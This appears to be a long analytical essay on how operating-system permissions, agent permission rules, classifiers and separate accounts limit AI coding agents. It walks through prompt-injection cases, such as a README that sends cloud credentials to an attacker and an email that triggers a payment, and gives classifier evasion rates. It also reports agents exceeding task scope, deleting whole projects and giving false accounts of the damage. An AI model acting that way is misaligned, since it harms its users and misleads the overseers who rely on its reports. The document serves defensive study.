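Prompt injection could let someone like Drake obtain a file he can't read himself. Suppose Ana asks her agent to install a software library, and Drake has written an installation step in its `README` that sends `~/.aws/credentials` to his server. If the agent carries out that step, Drake obtains a cloud key. The kernel receives a request from a process with uid 1000 to read a file owned by uid 1000, and allows it.

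The agent now resembles a confused deputy much more closely. It meets the four conditions of *Proof-of-Continuity* if leaving a text where an agent will read it counts as sending a request. For Siu and colleagues, however, a confused deputy takes its orders from an authenticated user who lacks the required permission, and they class Drake's `README` as indirect prompt injection.

It also resembles the Trojan horse of 1987, but Drake's original program contained its hidden routine, so an expert could have found the routine by examining the program before Doe ran it. Ana's agent could pass any such examination and still pick up the harmful instruction from a text file a month later. Removing the execute bit from `README` would not prevent this, because the agent only needs to read the file.

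*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. Hardy's compiler, for example, took one file name from its own code and another from its user, and needed only a way to use a different authority for each. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts the next token. David C concludes that developers can reduce the risk but may never eliminate it.

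*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) follows a planted instruction through a chain of agents. A user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service at the end of the chain can identify its caller but can't determine that a sentence in an email caused the call. The formal argument applies here as it does to the kernel, because the user's request for a summary is not among the service's inputs.

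Planted instructions may not look suspicious. *AIRGuard* (2026) uses the term "authority confusion" for the failure in which an agent treats text that an attacker has influenced as enough reason to act. Each step, such as inspecting a script or installing a package, may look useful by itself. Checking that an email address is valid and appears in a relevant document doesn't help if whoever wrote the document put it there to receive stolen data.

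An agent also can't simply ignore instructions in files. Ana wants it to follow the genuine installation steps in `README`, just as someone using a cooking assistant wants it to use the oven temperature given in a recipe. Siu and colleagues allow outside instructions that serve the user's objective. They make an exception for a recipe page containing an instruction to pay with the card ending in 9876, because only the user should choose the card, even though paying serves the purchase. But their combined formula doesn't capture this exception. It requires every action to serve the objective, and it accepts an unauthenticated source whenever the action does so. Any action that meets the first condition therefore also meets the condition on sources, and the formula would accept the card. A check based on file attributes has no chance of making a distinction that even researchers who set out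 to formalise it have trouble stating.

The four situations compare as follows:

| Situation | Cause of the harmful operation | Authority used | Could the person whose input caused it have done it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake's program | a routine Drake hid in the program | Doe's | no |
| Hardy's compiler | a file name from a user | the compiler's licence | no |
| Agent, nothing planted | the agent's choice of plan for Ana's request | Ana's | yes |
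| Agent, planted text | an instruction Drake wrote in a file | Ana's | no |

### Whether a more reliable agent would be enough

If agents always chose what their users wanted, the kernel would not need to tell intention from decision. Better models help, but it does not follow that the problem will disappear as they improve. An agent that recognises irreplaceable papers is safer than Rodney, which could only take account of what its makers had described.

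Small error rates add up over many commands and sessions. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in a session, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying something its user values. If the errors are independent, about 0.2 percent of sessions will include such a loss. One user may accept that risk, but a million sessions would produce about 2,000 losses, and the permission check would allow every one that involved only the user's own files.

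People also delete the wrong files, and nobody expects the kernel to check what Ana meant when she types `rm`. If her agent is at least as careful as she is, the kernel's inability to detect accidents matters no more for the agent than for her. But an agent may work much faster than she does, so the same error rate per command can produce more losses in a day.

The comparison is less reassuring about attacks, because an error rate measured on ordinary tasks doesn't predict how often an agent will err when somebody is trying to cause an error. Drake can run the same agent on his own machine, reword his `README` until the attack works, and then publish it where thousands of other people's agents will read it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that agents use real authority on the basis of model judgements that may be wrong or manipulated, and that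 better detection can reduce this risk but not remove it.

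## Rules and prompts inside the agent program, and the damage on record

The agent program has information the kernel lacks, including Ana's request and the command it is about to run, so it is a natural place for rules about what the agent should leave alone. Softbot researchers proposed such rules in 1994, and coding agents now have several.

### Constraints in a softbot's planner

Weld and Etzioni (1994) took the title of *The First Law of Robotics* from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They wanted a definition of harm that a planner could check quickly, so they used constraints, and the planner could accept any plan that reached the goal without breaking one. If they had instead given every possible state of the world a score, a planner might have had to examine every plan to find the best one.

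A `dont-disturb` constraint contains a condition that the agent must not make false. Their example protects files that have no backup:

```
dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", and *f* can stand for anything. The condition holds for `paper.tex` if it has a copy on tape or still exists as a file. Deleting the only copy makes both halves false.

The formal definition covers every step of a plan. Let *W0* be a description of the world at the start and *Wj* a description after the *j*-th of *n* actions. Let *C* be the condition, and let θ be a substitution that puts a particular name in place of each variable, such as `paper.tex` for *f*. The plan satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every θ:

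```
if W0 ⊨ Cθ, then Wj ⊨ Cθ
```

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on the right follows from the description on the left. Anything that met the condition at the start must therefore still meet it after each action, so a plan that deletes a paper fails even if it restores the paper two steps later.

The agent doesn't have to repair existing violations. If a constraint protects Ana's files from other readers and one of those files is already readable by everyone, the agent may leave it that way. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every `dont-disturb` constraint, so these constraints can't contradict one another.

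The planner applies the test before it adds an action to the plan. It compares each effect of the action with each constraint, using a function called `violation`, which works out when the effect would break the constraint. For `rm paper.tex`, the effect is that `paper.tex` is no longer a file. The condition can then hold only if the paper is on tape, so the function returns "`paper.tex` is not on tape" as the circumstance in which the deletion does harm. If the function finds a possible conflict, the planner has four repairs to choose from:

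- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new harm and the planner can add it. This doesn't help here, because `paper.tex` exists.
- **Confront.** Some effects occur only under a certain condition, and the planner can add the goal of making that condition false first. `rm` deletes the file unconditionally, so this doesn't help either.
- **Evade.** The planner can add a goal that removes the harmful circumstance. In this case it would copy `paper.tex` to tape.
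- **Refuse.** The planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The softbot can therefore delete the paper after backing it up, or find space elsewhere. If neither is possible, it must refuse the user's request, because `dont-disturb` constraints take priority over orders.

Each call to `violation` is fast, and its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The constraints can still slow the planner down, because ruling out an easy plan may force a much longer search, which might never end.

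A `restore` constraint is weaker and asks the agent to clean up after itself. With *G* as the user's goal, the plan has to satisfy this condition for every θ:

```
if W0 ⊨ Cθ, then Wn ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ
```

Only the final state, *Wn*, matters here, and the user's goal can override the constraint. Under `restore(compressed(f))`, a softbot that uncompresses old mail to search it has to compress it again afterwards. If Ana asked for an uncompressed file, the softbot can leave that file uncompressed. Weld and Etzioni expected tidiness to be fairly easy on Unix because so many commands have an inverse, as `compress` has `uncompress`, but `rm` has no inverse.

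### What the constraints assume

The planner needs complete and correct information about the initial state. It also assumes that nobody else changes anything and that every command's effects are fully predictable and listed in its description.

The last assumption matters most, because `violation` checks only the description, not the command itself. If the description of `mv` omitted that it can overwrite an existing file, the planner would find no conflict in moving a draft to `paper.tex`, and Ana would lose the old paper.

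Rodney's makers could try to write full descriptions of its commands because there were only a few dozen. But Rodney started with little information about the files on its machine, and other people were using the same network. Weld and Etzioni ended by asking how to relax the assumptions of complete information and an unchanging world. A coding agent is even further than Rodney from meeting those assumptions. Nobody can write a fixed list of the effects of `make`, because it runs whatever commands the project's Makefile contains.

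Somebody also has to think of the constraint. The one in the tape example would make a softbot back up compiled program files that Ana could recreate in a minute. A constraint limited to LaTeX files would avoid this but leave her photographs unprotected. Still, a constraint could supply what she left out of her request for disk space, and she would need to write it only once.

In July 1994, Etzioni and Weld called these ideas "preliminary and as yet unimplemented" and said softbot safety needed much more investigation. They therefore had no results from a running softbot showing how often the constraints would prevent damage or block useful work.

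### Instructions, permission rules and filters

Ana can give a coding agent a similar rule in plain English. Many agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of a session (`CLAUDE.md` in Claude Code). If she writes "never delete anything in `papers`" there, the sentence becomes part of the language model's input. The model can interpret far more than Rodney's planner could, so it may well apply the rule to a folder of papers with a different name. But nothing checks each command against the sentence. According to Anthropic's documentation, such instructions affect what Claude tries to do but "don't change what Claude Code allows".

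Permission rules are stricter because the framework enforces them regardless of the model's output. In Claude Code, a rule can allow a tool call, refuse it or prompt the user for approval. The framework checks for a matching refusal first, then for a rule that requires approval, and then for one that allows the call, so a broad refusal overrides a narrower permission.

The products differ widely in their defaults. Zhong and colleagues compared six of them, including the number of built-in rules for recognising safe or dangerous shell commands:

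| Product | File changes in the project by built-in tools | Default rules for shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | ask | about 150 |
| Codex | allow | 120 |
| OpenCode | allow | 10 |
| Gemini CLI | ask | 75 |
| Cursor | allow | none |
| Copilot in VS Code | ask | 122 |

The rules for shell commands filter text by comparing the command line with patterns, and some products need thousands of lines of code to do it. The main difficulty is that a command's text is a poor guide to what it does, because its effect can change from day to day and other commands can have the same effect.

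A filter that checks only a command's text treats `make clean` the same way every time, even if somebody has changed the Makefile. Weld and Etzioni's test checked effects, which required a correct description of every command. A text filter can handle commands that nobody has described, but it can't predict what they will do.

Anthropic's documentation says that a rule against a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The UT Austin lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* call such rules guardrails against accidents. The instructor's settings allow every shell command except about twenty that are well known to be disastrous. He relies on backups kept elsewhere and on reviewing the changes afterwards, and he warns students not to start with the same settings.

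### Why the rules don't bind child processes

Suppose Ana adds a rule that forbids her agent to read anything in `/home/ana/letters`. The framework, running as process 940, loads the rule into its memory. When the model calls the built-in reading tool on `letter.txt`, the framework finds the rule and returns a refusal. It never makes the system call to open the file, so the kernel does not check the file's permissions.

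Later the agent runs the project's test program, which contains a mistake and searches Ana's whole home directory:

1. The framework calls `fork`. The new process, 952, starts with a copy of the framework's memory, including Ana's rule.
2. Process 952 calls `execve` to run the test program. The kernel discards the old memory, and the rule goes with it. The uid is still 1000.
3. The test program tries to open `letter.txt` for reading.

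The kernel allows this, because Ana owns the letter and its mode lets her read it.

The framework could have refused to start the test program, but once the program is running, it makes its own system calls without going through the framework. According to the UT Austin slides, the rules "govern tool calls, not the processes they start". The University of Vermont similarly warns its users that a control on the built-in tools doesn't automatically cover the programs that the shell tool starts.

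Only a mechanism that the kernel enforces, such as a sandbox, can change what the kernel allows. A sandbox adds restrictions to the uid scheme, and child processes inherit them. Anthropic recommends its sandbox to users who want to stop every process from accessing a path.

The rules are usually stored in files that belong to Ana, so any process with her uid has permission to change them. An organisation can impose rules that its staff, including Ana, can't override. But the agent program still applies those rules, and they have no more effect on the test program than her own rule had.

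### Asking the user

A permission prompt asks Ana to decide, and she knows what she wants, but it helps only if she reads and understands the command. Zhong and colleagues show Codex asking permission to replace one word in a file. The command it displays has several lines of checks and error messages, with the edit in the middle.

Claude Code users accept 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and worth approving, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

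The same article reports better evidence from an experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after testers had seen 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so Ana might be more careful with her papers. But the decline over a session fits the behavior of other users, who turn permission prompts off as they accumulate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts entirely.

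### Asking a second model

Anthropic's alternative is to have a classifier, which is a separate call to a language model, judge the agent's actions in place of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment (937 of 1,053).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file edits inside the project go ahead without review, but most shell commands go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad command, or the contents of files and web pages, which may contain planted instructions. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user's messages cover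 it.

One case from the company's incident log resembles Ana's. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a Git repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. The classifier should block the deletion, because the request was vague and the loss would be permanent.

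This is an attempt to estimate *w(h)*, the term in the formal argument for the answer the user would give if asked. In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not obviously agreed to overwrite the project's history.

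The set of 52 is small, and later versions of the classifier may do better. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. However, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even with the safeguards off, so most of that resistance came from the models.

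Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

The evidence suggests that the classifier is better than a tired user at catching obviously dangerous commands. It is less clear whether it is better than an attentive user, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The classifier evaluates a tool call before it runs, so if it approves the test program, the kernel will still let that program read Ana's letters.

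### The study of 290 reports

The largest collection of evidence on how these safeguards fail comes from Zhong and colleagues, who gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 agent frameworks. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

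The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (demonstrated attacks), and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work.

The figures for damage cover the 207 incidents and exploits, leaving out reports that lacked the relevant information:

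| Question | Reports with an answer | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | 207 | unintended writes 44%, deletions 39%, reads that leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | 205 | inside the project 58%, outside it 42% |
| Could the user recover? | 180 | not fully 40%, with considerable effort 29%, easily 31% |
| How did the agent react? | 152 | carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |

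The 40 percent consists of total losses (23 percent) and partial ones (17 percent). A leaked password also counts as irreversible, because replacing it doesn't undo the leak. An earlier version of the paper attributes 65 percent of the damage to shell commands, which the rules for built-in file tools don't cover.

Several reports describe the kind of mistake that Weld and Etzioni assumed would not happen. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell uses that character as shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. Another moved documents out of Apple's iCloud storage by copying them and removing the originals. The local files were empty placeholders, so the copies were empty too, and the user lost 110 legal documents. A planner with a wrong description of `cp` or wrong information about the disk would have made the same errors,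 and its own test would not have caught them.

The researchers also looked for causes in all 290 reports and often found more than one per report. The model contributed to 168, the framework to 218, and the user's part in reviewing actions to 105. Models pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports and exceeded the scope of the task in 50. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code.

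Written instructions failed in 56 reports. Sometimes the model had the instruction and ignored it. In 28 reports, the framework had dropped the instruction when it shortened the record of a long session to make room. A better model wouldn't help in those cases unless the framework also kept the instruction. Planted instructions played a part in only 21 reports, but a victim may never notice such an attack, so the true number could be much higher.

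Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports, or 28 percent. These users had turned off approval prompts, often to avoid hundreds of them in a session. Strict rules can also lead people to turn off protections. One Cursor user disabled the protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

None of these percentages is a rate of harm per use. To calculate one, the researchers would need to know how many sessions people ran and how many ended in damage, but they have only the cases that somebody chose to make public. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Gemini for 32, but Claude Code may have more users, or users who report more problems, so the counts don't show that it is three times as dangerous.

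The selection probably also distorts the proportions. Someone who restores a file in ten seconds has little reason to write about it, so irreversible losses may well make up less than 40 percent of all damage. Leaks of secrets may be more common than the reports suggest because they can go unnoticed, although security researchers look for them and publish what they find. The 28 percent figure for automatic approval doesn't show that it raises the risk, because the study doesn't report how many users who suffered no damage had also turned off the prompts.

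The reports show that the failures happen across many products and take various forms. The researchers concluded from this that agents can't reliably limit their own effects on files, so they built a filesystem that does more to limit those effects.

### The interruption at Amazon

A dispute over an incident at Amazon shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility between a person's permissions and an agent's choice. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system used by customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to The Standard's summary of the report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

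In its reply, *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. The newspaper had also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false.

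Amazon argued that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions in its cloud) could cause the same trouble with any developer tool or commands typed by hand. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. On this reading, a person passed on too much authority, and it was more or less a coincidence that an agent used it.

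Gizmodo disagreed, noting that although a person could have made the same error, an AI agent had made this one. The Financial Times account also suggests that the agent's place in the organisation mattered. The Decoder reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS would normally require it.

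The agent's position was much like that of a process running as Ana, although AWS roles are not Unix user IDs. The agent decided to delete the environment, and its role allowed it to. A narrower role or a different decision would have prevented the deletion. Amazon is right that the fault in the permissions was independent of AI, but that doesn't show that an engineer with the same role would have been just as likely to delete the environment.

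Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to defend it, while the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. The published accounts don't include the engineer's instructions to the agent or a log of its actions, so an outsider can't tell whether the agent misread a clear request or chose a drastic way to carry out a vague one.

A similar argument followed in March over several other incidents at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before staff were due to discuss the document. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have.

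After the December interruption, AWS began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems. This requirement applies whether an engineer or an agent makes the mistake, and it doesn't depend on the agent recognising that it is about to make one.

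## Giving the agent its own account

Rules inside an agent program don't restrict the commands it starts, but the kernel gives each of those commands a uid. If Ana's agent runs under a uid other than hers, the permission bits protect her letters from it just as they do from any other user. In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories built one agent that had its own account and others that ran as their users.

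### The visitorbot and the userbots

*An Experiment in the Design of Software Agents* (Kautz, Selman and colleagues, 1994) describes the visitorbot, an agent that scheduled visits to a laboratory by email. It did work that had fallen to the visitor's host: announcing the visit, finding out when colleagues could meet the visitor, and fitting their answers into a timetable. The agent had its own login account, `visitorbot`, and the mail system passed each message for that account to the agent program.

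When incoming mail triggers a program, Unix mail software normally runs it under the uid of the receiving account. The visitorbot would therefore have had no more access to the staff's private files than any other colleague. It also couldn't open windows on their screens, so it emailed them forms to fill in. Small editing errors often made a form unreadable to the program, and a person had to sort it out. Everyone except the hosts objected to using the visitorbot, because it only made their lives harder.

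The researchers then added a personal agent, called a userbot, for each user. The visitorbot sent its questions to the userbots, and each userbot opened a window where its owner could click on suitable times. This almost eliminated the errors. Some users still disliked windows that popped up whenever a message arrived, so the next version normally waited until the owner asked to see the messages.

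A userbot had its own mail alias but ran under its owner's uid. When mail arrived at the alias, the mail system started the userbot program with that uid, so it could open a window on the owner's display. For the visitorbot to open a window on a user's display, each user would have had to admit its machine with the `xhost` command, and users might not have known which machine that was.

The aliases also kept messages between agents out of users' mailboxes. Users generally refused to let a program delete their incoming mail, and if it could only read the mail, the agents' messages would have piled up. But the userbot still ran under its owner's uid, so the kernel would have let it delete the owner's mail anyway.

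They had to rely on the userbot's code instead. It accepted only a few types of message, such as a request to choose between meeting times, and Kautz and colleagues considered the system secure to the extent that the routines handling those messages were secure. That argument is reasonable for a small program with fixed routines, but it doesn't apply to a coding agent, which can run almost any command.

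Running as its owner also let each userbot read a private directory containing, for example, the owner's schedule or unlisted telephone number. The visitorbot, which served the whole laboratory, didn't need to hold this information.

Michael Coen, who worked on the experiment, later built a system for writing such agents. In *SodaBot* (Coen, 1994), he asked who would install an unknown program "capable of autonomously sending e-mail in their name". He therefore let owners turn an agent's abilities on and off, including its ability to change their mail file. These switches were part of the agent software, like the permission rules in a modern framework.

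### Setting up the account on Linux

Suppose Ana wants an agent to work on a website, and to have access to nothing else of hers. She can set this up in six steps, the first three of which need superuser rights:

1. Create a user called `ana-agent` with uid 1005. Most Linux systems also create a main group with the same number.
2. Create a group called `site`, with number 2100, and add both accounts to it.
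3. Create a directory for the website that belongs to Ana and the new group, and close it to everybody else.
4. Close Ana's home directory to other users, if it is still open to them. Ubuntu, for example, let all users read new home directories until version 21.04.
5. Give the new account the few credentials it needs.
6. Start the agent under the new uid.

The commands for the first four steps are below. The superuser runs all of them except the last, which Ana can run herself because she owns her home directory:

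```
useradd -m -u 1005 ana-agent
groupadd -g 2100 site
usermod -aG site ana
usermod -aG site ana-agent
mkdir /srv/site
chown ana:site /srv/site
chmod 2770 /srv/site
chmod 700 /home/ana
```

The 2 at the front of 2770 is the set-group-ID bit. On a directory, it makes new files take the directory's group instead of the primary group of whoever creates them. Ana has to log out and back in before her own processes have the new group.

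The new account starts with an almost empty home directory and none of Ana's keys. The agent needs a key for its language model. It also needs access to the website's repository to publish changes, so Ana creates a new SSH key pair for the agent and registers the public key with GitHub for that repository alone.

She then starts the agent from her own terminal:

```
sudo -u ana-agent -i
cd /srv/site
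umask 002
agent
```

`sudo` uses its superuser rights to start a shell with uid 1005 and that account's groups. In its usual configuration it drops most of Ana's environment variables, so the agent doesn't inherit `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` or any access keys she has exported.

This setup should also have closed the leak that Huang found on his Raspberry Pi, as long as he connected his editor under his own account and not the agent's. The editor's socket was in `/run/user/1000`, a directory that other ordinary users can't enter.

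The agent now has uid 1005 and groups 1005 and 2100. The table shows what it can do, assuming it can search the directories further up each path.

| File | Owner, group, mode | Owner, group, mode of its directory | Read | Overwrite | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/diary.txt` | 1000, 1000, 0600 | 1000, 1000, 0700 | no | no | no |
| `/srv/project/plan.txt` | 1001, 2000, 0664 | 1001, 2000, 0755 | yes | no | no |
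| `/srv/site/index.html` | 1000, 2100, 0664 | 1000, 2100, 2770 | yes | yes | yes |
| `/srv/site/licence.txt` | 1000, 2100, 0640 | 1000, 2100, 2770 | yes | no | yes |
| `/srv/site/new.css` | 1005, 2100, 0664 | 1000, 2100, 2770 | yes | yes | yes |

When the agent ran as Ana, it had full access to her diary and could overwrite Ben's plan. The new account doesn't belong to `staff`, but it can still read the plan because Ben lets every user read it. A separate account stops the agent from reading a file only if the file or a directory above it is closed to other users.

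Ana has tried to protect `licence.txt` by making it read-only for the group. The agent can't change the file's mode, because it no longer owns Ana's files. But it can delete the file and create another with the same name, since it has write permission on the directory.

The sticky bit would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from using Git and many editors to change files that belong to Ana. These tools change a file by creating a new one and putting it in the old one's place, which requires permission to remove the old one.

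### The trouble with shared files

Files the agent creates belong to uid 1005. Ana can edit them if their group has write permission, but she can't change their mode or become their owner without superuser rights. Files she wrote can also end up belonging to the agent, because Git replaces them when the agent switches to another version of the project. If the agent creates a directory with mode 0700 and puts files in it, Ana can't open or delete that directory without superuser rights, even though she owns the parent directory.

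The `umask 002` line lets Ana edit the agent's files. Under the common umask of 022, they would have mode 0644, and she could only read them. She needs the same setting for her own files in the directory. If she applies it to her whole session, her new files elsewhere also become writable by their group. That is harmless if her main group contains only her, but if everyone's main group is `staff`, it gives her colleagues write access to those files.

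A default access control list on the shared directory is tidier, because Linux then ignores the umask for files created there. It still doesn't help when a program requests mode 0600, as programs often do for temporary files, or when Ana moves in a file from her home directory, because the file keeps its old group and mode.

Since April 2022, Git has also refused to work in a repository that belongs to another user, unless the person running it has listed the directory as safe. A repository's settings can name programs for Git to run, so without this check Drake could leave a repository in a shared place, and his program would run under Ana's uid when she typed `git status` in it.

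Ana owns the website's repository, so Git refuses to run for the agent until the agent's account lists `/srv/site` as safe. That exception doesn't put Ana at risk, but she is still more exposed than the agent because it can write to `.git`, where the settings are. If the agent adds a command to those settings, perhaps because of a planted instruction, Git may run that command as uid 1000 the next time Ana uses Git in the repository. Git doesn't warn her about this, because it checks who owns the repository but not who else can write to it.

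The same problem affects any code in the directory. If Ana runs `make` or the website's test program, code the agent wrote runs under her uid and can open her diary. The new account restricts the agent's processes, but not programs the agent writes and somebody else runs. To guard against this, Ana can run builds and tests as `ana-agent` too, or she can give the agent a separate copy of the repository and read its changes before she merges them into hers. A separate copy also avoids most of the trouble with ownership and modes.

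### Screens, keys and signals

To check how the website looks, the agent may want to open a browser window. Ana's graphical session normally accepts only her own programs. Under the X Window System, which the userbots also used, she can admit the agent with one command:

```
xhost +si:localuser:ana-agent
```

However, a program admitted this way can usually read what Ana types in other windows and send keystrokes to them. The agent could type a command into her terminal, and the command would run under uid 1000. Allowing this access therefore removes nearly all the protection of the separate account. A safer option is a browser that runs without a window, or an invisible second display under the agent's own uid.

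Suppose the agent has to install the finished site on the server where Ana has uid 5012. If she copies her own SSH key into the agent's account, the agent gets all of her authority on the server, despite its separate uid on the laptop. She could limit this by giving the agent a second account on the server, or a key that the server accepts only for one fixed command, such as the one that updates the site. If the agent needs containers and Ana adds it to the `docker` group, it gets the equivalent of root on the laptop, which is more than she has without `sudo`.

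The new uid also stops the agent from ending Ana's editor with a signal or attaching a debugger to her browser. Ana now needs `sudo` to signal the agent from another window, but `sudo pkill -u ana-agent` signals all of its processes at once, including any it left in the background.

She can also use a firewall rule to block network traffic from uid 1005 without cutting off her own browser. The agent program must still reach its language model, so she has to allow that connection. Alternatively, the agent program can keep running as Ana and start only its commands under the new uid.

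### One uid for each app on Android

Android uses the Linux kernel but assigns uids to applications. When Ana installs a game, it might get uid 10123 and a private directory, while her mail program has uid 10124 and its own directory. The game can't open the mail program's files, whereas Solitaire on a desktop computer could search its player's email.

Android can also separate several people who share one device. It multiplies the person's number by 100,000 and adds the application's number, so for person 10 the same game runs as uid 1010123.

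An app sends a request to a system service to use contacts, the camera and other things outside its own directory. The service runs in a different process and checks whether the user has given the app permission. Ana can therefore let the game read her contacts without also giving it access to her mail.

Sharing files was harder to get right. Android kept photographs and downloads in a common area, and an app with permission to use that storage could read other apps' files there. Versions 10 and 11 restricted this. An app can now let the user choose a document in a system-controlled window, and the app receives access only to that document. This resembles the shell passing `cat` an open file, because Ana's choice of document also grants access to it.

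The approach works well for apps that mostly keep their own data. But a coding agent is useful largely because it changes files that its user and other programs created, so it would soon need access to much more than a private directory.

### Codex's two accounts on Windows

OpenAI first tried to confine Codex on Windows without a separate account. Each Windows process has a token that lists the identities the process can use. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the prototype ran commands under the user's identity with a restricted token. A command could write to a file only if both the user and a special identity that existed only for the sandbox had permission. Codex gave that identity write access to the project but not to `.git`. That restriction would also block the attack on Ana's Git settings described above.

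The prototype couldn't reliably block network access. It set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore them and open a connection directly. Windows Firewall could have enforced a block, but its rules couldn't match the sandbox's special identity. A rule for the user would also have matched the user's own programs, the same problem Ana has with a Linux rule for uid 1000.

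OpenAI created two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and firewall rules that block outgoing connections from the offline one. The Codex program still runs as the user, but it uses a small helper to start commands under one of these accounts, much as some servers split work between more and less privileged processes. InfoQ (2026) reported on the design in June.

The new accounts caused another problem. Windows users can't normally read each other's profile directories (like home directories on Unix), so many ordinary commands would have failed. The setup program gives the sandbox accounts permission to read the user's profile, along with the main system and program directories. Wiesen says the aim is to give them read access equivalent to the user's own.

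The two accounts limit what Codex's commands can change and whether they can use the network, but do little to stop them from reading the user's files. A command run under the offline account can't itself send a stolen key to Drake, but it can print the key, and the framework then passes the output to the language model.

OpenAI's guide for Codex users, *Windows*, recommends this design, but an administrator has to approve the setup. On company machines that forbid new local accounts or firewall changes, Codex falls back on a restricted token under the user's own identity, which the guide calls weaker but still useful. Both versions may be short-lived. A Codex code change dated 17 September 2026, listed in an index by Navigara, describes both sandboxes as "legacy" next to a newer system from Microsoft.

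### Microsoft's accounts for agents

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) announced that agents would get separate standard accounts, which have no administrator rights. The main example was Copilot Actions, an agent that operates a user's applications. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the preview as of that December. The feature was off by default, only an administrator could turn it on, and doing so enabled it for every user of the machine.

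The agent worked in its own Windows session, with a separate desktop. It could ask for read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the newer preview versions, the user could choose to always allow an agent access, be asked each time, or never allow it. The setting covered all six folders together, which is where most people keep their most important files. If Ana's papers were in Documents and she allowed access, the separate account would no longer protect them.

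A user who tried to shut down the computer while Copilot was busy might see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC," one unintended effect of Windows treating the agent as another user.

Agents on Windows also use separate tool programs through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. According to pre-release documentation from Microsoft, these tools normally run under a separate agent account too, with internet access but without direct access to the user's credentials or open windows. Users grant file access to the application they work with, not to each tool. If Ana lets one tool read her documents, every other tool that the application uses can read them as well, much as programs running under a single uid share authority.

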